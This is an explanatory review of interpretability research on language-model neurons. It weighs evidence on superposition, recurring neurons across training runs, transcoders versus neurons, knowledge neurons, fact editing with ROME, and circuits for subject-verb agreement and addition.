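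If there are fewer neurons than features, some neurons must serve several features, and these features can interfere both when only one is present and when they are present together. Suppose features A and B are each either present or absent, each has a vector of length 1, and the dot product of the two vectors is 0.5. A neuron that uses A's vector as its input weights gets a dot product of 1 when only A is present, 0.5 when only B is present, and 1.5 when both are.

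Alternating interference is the risk of mistaking B alone for A. A ReLU neuron can avoid it with an offset of −0.5. If its output weights double the result, A alone gives 1 and B alone gives 0. But A and B together give 2, which looks like A at double strength. To avoid this simultaneous interference, the neuron would have to respond equally to inputs of 1 (A alone) and 1.5 (both), but not at all to 0.5 (B alone). A single ReLU or GELU neuron cannot do this because these functions flatten low inputs, not high ones.

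How often each problem arises depends on how common the features are. If A and B occur independently, each on a share p of tokens, exactly one is present on 2p(1 − p) of tokens and both are present on p². For p = 0.001, that is about 0.2% of tokens and one token in a million. For p = 0.1, it is 18% and 1%. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, so simultaneous interference is 100 times larger relative to the benefit at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.001. Simultaneous interference disappears if the features never occur together.

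Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because each is rare and only one can end at a given token. Each phrase is also either present or absent, and a neuron can detect it from just the current token and the one before it.

A feature for French text is harder to represent with shared neurons. A model has to infer the language of a text from many small clues, so it may represent "this text is French" as a matter of degree. With graded features, even alternating interference is harmful. In the example above, A at a strength of 0.4 gives a dot product of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from B alone. The French feature also applies to nearly every token of a French passage, alongside many other features, and matters to most predictions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected models to give each such context feature its own neuron.

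### How well the premises hold

Nobody has counted the features in a layer of a real language model. As the example of names shows, a model must distinguish a great many people, but it could do this by combining features for occupation, nationality and century of birth rather than having a separate feature for each person. Gurnee and colleagues consider the premise evidently true, but they acknowledge that proving superposition conclusively would require identifying more features than neurons.

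The evidence about interference comes mostly from toy models, small networks that researchers train on artificial features. In these networks, features are more likely to share a neuron if they seldom occur together. The evidence about graded features is weaker. One toy model fit at most about five graded features into two dimensions, while another fit far more binary ones. But the binary features were also mutually exclusive, so either property could explain the difference.

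The inference from these premises to dedicated context neurons is the weakest step in the argument. Languages are nearly as mutually exclusive as phrases, since a token is rarely part of both a French text and a German one. One neuron could therefore respond to both languages with little downside, as long as later layers had some other way to tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical neuron that responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. If French does have its own neuron, this is more likely because French is common and useful than because it overlaps with other languages.

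French could also share a neuron with a rare English phrase, since the two never occur at the same token. A neuron that fired on French text and on "prime factors" would look like a French neuron in almost any sample. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case when they probed for the titles of research papers. One neuron identified titles with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which barely affected the score because they made up so little of the non-title text. Section headings resemble titles, but an equally rare, unrelated feature would have been just as hard to notice.

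### Copying a layer into fewer neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran an experiment where the number of features is known if each neuron of an existing layer counts as a feature. They took the 10,240-neuron MLP from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and trained new MLPs of the same design, with 10,240 neurons or fewer, to reproduce its output. They counted an original neuron as copied if some new neuron's input and output vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's.

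The table gives the results. The third column is calculated from the second, assuming that each copy takes up one new neuron.

| Neurons in the new MLP | Original neurons copied | Share of the new neurons that are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7% |

An MLP with 1,280 neurons copied almost none of the original neurons, although it had enough to copy 12.5% of them. It still reproduced 85% of the variation in the original output, compared with 98% for the full-sized MLP. With fewer neurons available, most of them came to do parts of several original neurons' work, as expected from the sharing argument.

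The neurons that did get copies were mostly those with the highest mean squared activation, a measure that combines how often and how strongly a neuron fires. This measure predicted which neurons were copied better when the new MLP was smaller, with the AUC rising from 0.73 for the largest MLP to 0.94 for the smallest. This supports the idea that common, important features get their own neurons, but it does not test the role of features that occur together.

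Neuron 4,300 in the original layer fires on the opening parenthesis of an aside. The new MLP with 2,560 neurons has no close match for it, but several punctuation neurons together reproduce much of its effect. The one that contributes most fires on dashes, and for 87% of the tokens that activate it most, neuron 4,300 is among the 32 most active neurons in the original layer. Here the new MLP saved neurons by merging features that occur together, which differs from sharing a neuron among features that never occur together. Merging works when the features need similar outputs, so that one vector can approximate both.

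The experiment is an imperfect model of ordinary training because the new MLPs learned to reproduce vectors rather than predict text, and because the original neurons may each respond to several features. Even the full-sized MLP failed to copy 27% of the neurons, so some failures are due to the difficulty of the task rather than a shortage of space.

### Few words, many concepts

Voita and colleagues offer a rival explanation, based on how often OPT's neurons fire. In the lower half of the network, many neurons never fire and the others fire rarely, whereas almost every neuron in the upper half fires on some of the text. They suggest that the lower layers have far fewer concepts per neuron than the upper layers. The lower layers mostly handle words and other patterns that could in principle be listed, so the model can assign neurons to them, especially if it is large. The upper layers handle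 fine-grained semantic concepts, which are too numerous to have a neuron each.

OPT's dead neurons are some evidence against the sharing argument, because a layer that was short of neurons would probably not leave 70% of them unused. But ReLU neurons can also die during training, so unused neurons don't prove that the layer had enough.

The evidence about the upper half is weaker, because a neuron can fire often without responding to many concepts. If a tenth of a text collection is French, a neuron that detects French perfectly fires on about a tenth of all tokens, far more often than any detector of a rare word. Voita and colleagues did not test upper-layer neurons for particular concepts. They also allow for exceptions, citing earlier work on neurons for facts in BERT.

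Much of the apparent conflict between the two explanations comes from comparing words with phrases. Surface patterns are few only if one leaves out phrases. OPT-66B has about 2.4 million neurons and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has enough neurons to give each word its own. But 50,000 tokens can form 2.5 billion pairs. If only one pair in a thousand were worth detecting, there would still be 2.5 million of them, slightly more than the model's total number of neurons.

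Words are as suitable for sharing neurons as phrases are, since most are rare and only one can occur at a given token. The OPT detectors therefore suggest that features suitable for sharing may still get their own neurons where neurons are plentiful.

The context features in the Pythia study are also a small and unusual group of concepts. There are perhaps a few hundred languages, programming languages and common document types, and each covers a large amount of text. Under both explanations, these features can have dedicated neurons, while narrow topics like medieval Polish law should share neurons, either because such topics are rare or because there are so many. The explanations still differ on how much sharing to expect in a typical lower layer compared with a typical higher one.

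Three differences between the studies make that disagreement hard to settle:

- **Size.** The best examples of shared neurons come from Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and the most word detectors from OPT-66B. Size may not explain everything, because the weight pattern that Gurnee and colleagues associate with sharing also appears in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B. But that pattern can have other causes.
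- **Activation function.** OPT uses ReLU, while Pythia and GPT-2 use GELU. Voita and colleagues point out that such design choices can affect how interpretable neurons are. Still, GPT-2 has many neurons for single words, so ReLU is not necessary for them.
- **Search method.** The OPT rule rejects any neuron whose firings are spread over many different words, however common such neurons are. Sparse probing accepts any neuron that separates a phrase from the negative examples, whatever else the neuron responds to. The OPT search could find only neurons with very few triggers, while the Pythia search could easily find neurons with many, and a single layer may contain both.

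The layers compared also differ. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in each layer work in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token and cannot detect phrases. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for phrase neurons from the second layer on, whereas the largest OPT models already have many word detectors in the first layer. Running both searches on every layer of one model would give a much better comparison.

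### What changes in larger models

If features share neurons because a model has too few, they should share less in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in seven Pythia models with probes that used between 1 and 256 neurons. For each type of feature, they compared how well the probes worked as the number of neurons fell.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but the trend varied by type of feature. Probes for programming languages and for facts about people, such as occupation, worked with fewer neurons in larger models. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. The smallest models needed the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties of the text.

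Gurnee and colleagues explain the gains with the hypothesis that models learn features in order of usefulness, so a larger model learns the same features as a smaller one, plus more of the rarer ones. Parts of speech are useful enough for even a small model to learn. Facts about people, and some context features, may get single neurons only in larger models.

Other features may split across several neurons in larger models. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalised as shouting in online posts. A probe for capital letters would then need three neurons instead of one, and the feature would seem less localised even though each neuron had become more specific. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing this by predicting a coarse neuron's activation in a small model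 from the sum of a few finer neurons in a larger one.

The flat result for compound words may not count against the idea that phrases get their own neurons once a model has enough of them. Many single neurons already separated each phrase almost perfectly from the hard negatives, which left little room for improvement. The largest model in the study also has only 6.9 billion parameters, while the jump in trigram detectors in OPT came at 30 billion.

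### Neurons that recur across training runs

Retraining a model gives indirect evidence about which neurons are shared between features. If a neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of features, another training run will probably produce a different mixture, and no neuron in the new model will fire on the same tokens. A neuron that represents one important feature is more likely to have a counterpart in the new model.

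In the 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues measured this with the correlations that they also used to compile their catalogue. For neuron i in one run, the measure is

excess_i = average over the other runs of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

The random mixtures provide a baseline. The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will have some correlation by chance, or because much of a layer responds to the same thing. The mixtures contain the same information as the neurons but don't line up with them. The excess over this baseline is therefore high only if the feature aligns with a single neuron in the other runs.

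For example, a "weather" neuron might have a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart and 0.2 with the best mixture, for an excess of 0.7. Another neuron might also have a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart, but 0.6 with the best mixture. Its excess is only 0.3, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.5 even though the neuron recurs.

A neuron can pass this measure even if another run splits its feature among a few neurons. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on every instance of a rare feature, and another run divides those instances equally among n neurons. The first neuron's correlation with each of them is about 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. With a baseline near zero, the neuron would pass if the feature were split among two or three neurons, but not five.

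Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium exceed the threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. (The 1,253 neurons reported for GPT-2 medium would be 1.27%.) Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models might have proportionally fewer recurring neurons. But Pythia 160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size alone cannot explain why GPT-2 small has a higher share.

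The recurring neurons look more specialised than the others. Their inputs to the activation function are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one feature. The other neurons' inputs roughly follow a bell curve, as a sum of many small, unrelated contributions would. This is consistent with many features sharing each neuron but doesn't prove it.

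Neurons for single words are the most common recurring type, but neurons for medical text and non-English text also recur, so each explanation has some support. The lack of a phrase category in the published list is little evidence that phrase neurons don't recur, because the automatic tests used to sort the neurons covered only properties of single tokens and passages.

Nandan and colleagues examined five training runs of GPT-2 small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through). The table gives the share of recurring neurons at three thresholds.

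| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Over 80% of the recurring neurons at one checkpoint were still recurring at the next. This share was highest in the last two layers, at over 90%, and lowest in layers 2 to 5. So most of the recurring neurons had appeared in the first quarter of training, though without earlier checkpoints it is unclear when.

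The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%. Nandan and colleagues compared one run with each of the others separately and averaged the four counts, so a neuron that matched in only one other run still contributed to the average. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 would count in two of their four comparisons, but not in the 2024 study, because its average is 0.475. Any such figure also depends heavily on the threshold. In the table, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five.

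### Transcoder units that copy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour, because so few neurons recur. Transcoders, which imitate MLPs, are meant to provide a better unit, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder units were copies of neurons in the original MLPs.

A unit counts as a copy if its input and output vectors each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some analyses) with those of the same neuron. A neuron's positive and negative activations are treated separately. Two random vectors of the length used in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so these matches are not coincidences.

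Copies are a minority of the units but on average fire more than ten times as often as the others. The table shows the copies' share of all unit activations in six of the thirteen transcoders examined, averaged over each half of the network.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
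| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

In Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features that copy a neuron are almost absent from the earliest layers but account for over half of activations from the middle layers onwards. In the second half of the layers, they average over 50% of activations in seven of the thirteen transcoders. Their proportion usually rises with depth, though it falls in two transcoders. The rise fits the view that features share neurons more in early layers, since a transcoder would gain little by copying a neuron that mixes many features. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention this as one possible cause, but they found that the proportion in early layers also depends on how they initialise and train the transcoder.

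A neuron that a transcoder unit copies can still respond to more than one feature. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron fires on both "red" and "transparent", and so does the transcoder unit that copies it. The share of copies therefore does not measure the share of neurons with a single meaning.

To find out which units are reliable, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the units in one that had a close match in the other. They did this at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with two kinds of transcoder. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of its most active units at each token, while a JumpReLU transcoder keeps every unit above a learned threshold.

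| Transcoder | Units that recur | Copies of neurons | Recurring units that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 units | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
| TopK, 256,000 units | 20,400 | 14,200 | 62% |
| TopK, 1 million units | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 units | 67,000 | 13,000 | 19% at most |

In most of the TopK transcoders, most recurring units are copies of neurons. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that neuron copies are the only units with a stable correspondence to the MLP. The JumpReLU result does not fit this claim well, because at least 54,000 of its recurring units match no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these units.

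The JumpReLU result also bears on whether there are more features than neurons. Layer 22 has 20,480 neuron directions, counting each sign separately. The million-unit TopK transcoder found about that many stable units, and the JumpReLU transcoder found over three times as many. The TopK count alone might suggest that the layer has no more features than neurons. The JumpReLU units could reflect features in superposition, or regularities in the text that help any transcoder of this kind reproduce the output.

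The researchers also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to tiny changes in their input, using the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each input entry on each output entry. In layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copies alone also scored about 0.3, and the other units alone scored 0.05. However, this comparison favours copies, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. A unit that correctly summarised fifty neurons acting together might match that sum poorly.

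### Probing neurons and transcoders on 113 tasks

Transcoders would still be the better unit if their features were easier to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them with neurons on 113 yes-or-no tasks from earlier research, covering subjects such as sentiment, news headlines, facts, code, languages and toxicity. For each task, they trained sparse probes at every layer and kept the best layer's result. The table gives the average AUC for four of the models, and the number of tasks on which one side won by more than 0.005 with a single unit.

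| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 | Tasks won by neurons | Tasks won by transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 | 18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 | 8 |

Neurons outperformed transcoders in all nine comparisons, at every k tested. Another set of averages in the paper gives smaller gaps, such as 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B, but neurons still score higher. Transcoders consistently did better on phrases, as they did in the test with 1,500 bigrams.

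A neuron can have a higher AUC than a transcoder unit without being more specific, because AUC counts small differences across all examples. Suppose a transcoder unit fires on 40% of the positive examples and never on a negative one. The other 60% of positives tie with the negatives at zero, so the AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.70. Suppose a neuron's activations follow the same bell curve on both sets, but shifted up by one standard deviation on the positives. No cut-off separates the two sets, yet the AUC is 0.76. Neurons' higher AUCs may come partly from weak activations of this kind, which transcoders discard.

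Neurons are also least specific at these weak activations. In the test with a language model judge, neurons matched transcoder units only when the judge saw their strongest activations. The copies reflect this difference. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fires about a third as often as its neuron, and only in contexts where the neuron also fires.

The case against using neurons as units of analysis is weaker for later layers than it was in 2024, because the units meant to replace neurons in those layers are often neurons with their weaker activations removed. The case remains strong for phrases in early layers and for any analysis that must account for everything a neuron responds to.

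Even in later layers, a common concept may have no neuron of its own. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate "красное", the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the Russian word. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding strings such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None is specific to red, but they have red in common.

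One of the TopK transcoders has units whose strongest examples contain only the word "red". The output vector of one such unit is close to 0.68 times that of the "red" and "transparent" neuron plus 0.38 times that of the colour neuron, with small contributions from two others. This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the unit's vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Voita and colleagues' explanation would lead one to expect a concept in a late layer to be spread over a few neurons in this way. But when another transcoder for the same layer was used to explain this prompt, the only units it contributed were copies of the three neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents "red" as a separate feature.

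## Whether the model depends on the neuron

A neuron may fire only on "weather" without the model depending on it, and the model may depend heavily on a neuron whose activations fit no simple description. Records of when neurons fire can't show which ones the model depends on, so researchers have to change the activations to find out.

### Duplicates, votes and later layers

Many of GPT-2's unigram neurons have near-duplicates, and Gurnee and colleagues also counted 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. Each of their five explanations for such duplication leads to a different expectation about what would happen if someone silenced one neuron or the whole group. (The expectations in the table are inferences from the explanations, not measurements.)

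| Explanation | Silencing one neuron | Silencing the group |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty on large weights favours splitting an output | Removes one share of the signal | Removes the signal |
| Dropout, which deletes random values during training, rewards spare copies | Changes little | Removes the signal |
| The extra neurons are left over from earlier in training | Changes nothing, if it is a leftover | Removes what the useful neuron supplied |
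| The neurons share a common word but respond to different rare features | Mostly harms the rare features | Harms the word and the rare features |
| Each neuron makes different errors, which the group averages out | Makes the signal noisier | Removes the signal |

Dropout is an unlikely cause of the duplicate neurons in these models. It deleted entries of the MLP's output, not individual neurons, so a second neuron writing to the same entries would not have protected against it. Few of the duplicates are exact copies, so they may well differ on rare features. Silencing one of the neurons for "on" could then leave the model's handling of "on" intact but damage a rare feature that nobody measured.

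Several neurons can also contribute to the same prediction without being duplicates. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the score of "forecast", giving it a total of 4, and the next-highest word scores 2.5. Silencing any one neuron leaves "forecast" ahead by 3 to 2.5, but silencing two puts it behind. If someone silenced the neurons one at a time and checked only the top prediction, they would conclude that none of them matters. Measuring the change in the probability of "forecast" would show that each one contributes.

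Later layers can also hide a neuron's contribution. Gurnee and colleagues connect GPT-2's suppression neurons with earlier reports of self-repair, in which some components offset damage to others. For example, a neuron might add 3 to the score of "forecast", and a suppression neuron in a later layer might subtract 2 in response. If researchers silence the first neuron, the second no longer subtracts 2, so the score falls by only 1.

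### Needed neurons that are not selective

A model may depend on polysemantic neurons that supply a signal nothing else does. It may also depend on neurons whose effects can't be described by a list of trigger words. These include entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence, and neurons that switch attention heads off, which Gurnee and colleagues found.

An attention head must distribute its attention over the available tokens, even when none of them is useful. In that case, many heads attend to the first token, which contributes very little. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the first token's output is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Neuron 3,594 in layer 4 influences how strongly one head in the next layer attends to the first token. When researchers deleted the neuron's positive contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token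 and the head's output grew. They measured the effect on the head, which doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on this neuron.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim that a model depends on a few neurons for something abstract is about facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". They used BERT, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. The version they studied has 36,864 MLP neurons.

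Their method gives each neuron a score for each prompt. Let P(v) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is fixed at v, and let a be its normal activation. The score is

a × ∫ P′(αa) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The score adds up the effect on the answer's probability, P, of gradually raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, a. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total is P(a) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. If the probability is 0.60 normally and 0.50 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.10. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

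A neuron might score high on one prompt because of the prompt's grammar or wording. The researchers therefore wrote each fact in several ways, using nearly nine templates per relation on average, and kept only neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on a large share of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required share for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

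Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, which would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.355. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31%. The reduction is expected, since the method selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. The small overlap between the neurons selected for different facts is better evidence. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09.

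The researchers also tested the neurons on text from the web. Average activation was 0.485 when the text mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out. But the missing word differs between these conditions, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" whenever "Dublin" is a likely answer would show the same contrast without representing that Dublin is a capital.

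Dai and colleagues then used the neurons to edit facts. To replace "Dublin" with another city, they subtracted the embedding of "Dublin" from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the embedding of the new city. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons are active on the relevant prompts and can influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that they stored the original fact, because the edit makes them promote the new word directly.

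In another experiment, the researchers removed four whole relations. For each one, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. Removing place of birth raised perplexity by 107% on that relation's own prompts and by 1% on other relations' prompts. The separation was less clear for place of work, where the increases were 141% and 10%. These neurons seem to matter more for some relations than for others.

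### Grammar found by the same method

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical, and looked for neurons responsible for the choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those".

The method found one neuron for each grammatical number. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less probable and most singular words more probable. The effect extended to words outside the search, including "two", "both" and "several". By the measures Dai and colleagues used, grammatical number was about as localised as facts and was found in the same layers.

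Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. This word can grammatically go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it usually goes with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, and they call what the neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

They also point out that the interventions rarely change the model's answer. On four sets of sentences that test agreement, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

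The low rates are evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in these neurons alone. The neurons could still store part of it, since a network in which many neurons contribute to an answer should usually give the same answer without a few of them. The same method also finds grammar, but that doesn't show that it fails to find facts, because a model could store both in similar ways. The effect on "scattered" is stronger evidence, because grammatical category and usage predict different results there, and the neuron's effect followed usage.

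Niu and colleagues found similar limits in ROME, a method that changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that a given subject leads to a new answer. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the prompts it was meant to change, but the edits generalised poorly. After an edit that changed its answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit changed its recommendation for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

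The first failure may not be a fair objection. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate associations, so changing one would not change the other. That would still be stored information, though less than what people usually mean by knowing a fact. The failure with "tooth pain" is a stronger objection because the direction of the question stays the same and only the wording changes.

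Calling a neuron conceptual requires checking its effects as carefully as its activations. A neuron for plurality should affect "several" but not "scattered", and a neuron for a fact should affect the answer however someone words the question. The plural neuron in BERT falls between a word list and a concept, since it affects many words beyond the four used to find it, but its effects aren't limited to grammatically plural words. Translation could provide another test. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes a search for knowledge neurons whose scores remain high across both queries and languages. A neuron that only promotes the English word for the answer should do badly on such a test.

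### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

If a model stores a fact in a particular place, one would expect edits to work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Their experiment concerns whole layers, not single neurons, but neuron edits rest on the same reasoning.

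They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle". In one example, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. They also used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers, and measured each edit's increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

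Tracing results hardly predicted where editing would work. Their correlation with editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME worked at almost every layer. Edits achieved on average over 96% of the possible increase at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. That success also makes edits weaker evidence of where a fact is stored, because an edit can add a new association strong enough to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one is. Getting a different answer by changing a neuron therefore shows that the neuron can control the answer, but not that the model normally stores the fact there.

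Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative when the task closely resembled it, with noise added to the subject and the correct answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

They conclude that understanding a model's mechanisms may not always help in changing its behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree with their reassessment of causal tracing but reject this conclusion. They argue that the editing methods fail because they change only MLP weights and leave out the rest of the process, so a fuller account that includes attention should lead to better control.

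### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Studies of circuits, the sets of connected units behind a behaviour, come closer to such an account. Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B using four types of sentence. The simplest begins "The parents", which should be followed by "are". In the others, the subject is inside another clause or more words separate it from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have". Each sentence is paired with a version whose subject is changed from singular to plural or the reverse. They chose neurons using 300 pairs per type and tested them on 40 others.

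Silencing 458,752 neurons one by one would be slow, so they estimated each neuron's importance with a method called RelP. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on the current sentence. For example, SiLU multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and RelP treats this factor as a constant. A single backward pass through the simplified model then gives the score

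(activation on the sentence − activation on its counterpart) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. If a neuron activates at 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. RelP is cheaper than the approach that Dai and colleagues used, which takes several passes, and in this study it also found smaller circuits.

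In the original model, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron at two token positions as two. These neurons alone preserve the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removes nearly all that the MLP neurons contribute to that preference. Neurons within the set may therefore duplicate one another, but the model's other neurons can do little to replace the set.

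The result covers a choice between two verb forms in four sentence patterns, with attention left intact. The connections between the neurons are less sparse than the neurons themselves. When the researchers started with the 1,000 top-scoring neurons and removed the weaker connections, they had to keep about 100,000 for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 that had informative descriptions in the Transluce catalogue. They sorted these by hand into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin".

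Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for five of the six groups, usually in the way the group's label suggests. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the sixth group, labelled "state", did not change the top answer, so only its descriptions support its label.

Some groups contain neurons that don't match the group's description. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". A search for neurons that fire only on Dallas or Austin would have missed both. The tests changed whole groups, so they don't show how much either neuron contributes.

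The researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the dataset's 50 examples by rescaling the activation of a single neuron, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, to between zero and twice its normal value. The neuron's description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. After the change, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin", for example, as if it had completed the first step of the reasoning but not the second.

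This neuron scored highest in its group, so locating a neuron did help change the model's behaviour in this case. This result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether changing the located place works better than changing other places. Answering their question for the capital neuron would require rescaling lower-scoring neurons by the same factors.

### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

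Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to one layer's MLP, again starting from what neurons write. They first trained a procedure to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the answer, so that copying only this part from one prompt to another changes the answer to match. The answer first appeared in this form just after the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. They then calculated how much of each neuron's output vector lies within those directions:

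ω = (length of the part within the directions) / (length of the whole vector)

Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 exceeded the threshold of 0.4. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set either these 28 or the layer's other neurons to zero, leaving all other layers intact.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
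| Adding numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Hours (up to 24 ahead) | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Weekdays (up to 7 ahead) | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months (up to 12 ahead) | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |

One question about months is which month comes six months after August. The researchers selected the 28 neurons using addition problems, so the damage to performance on the other three tasks is good evidence that the neurons perform a general operation. In another experiment that supports this, they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from the August question into an addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Across the month questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

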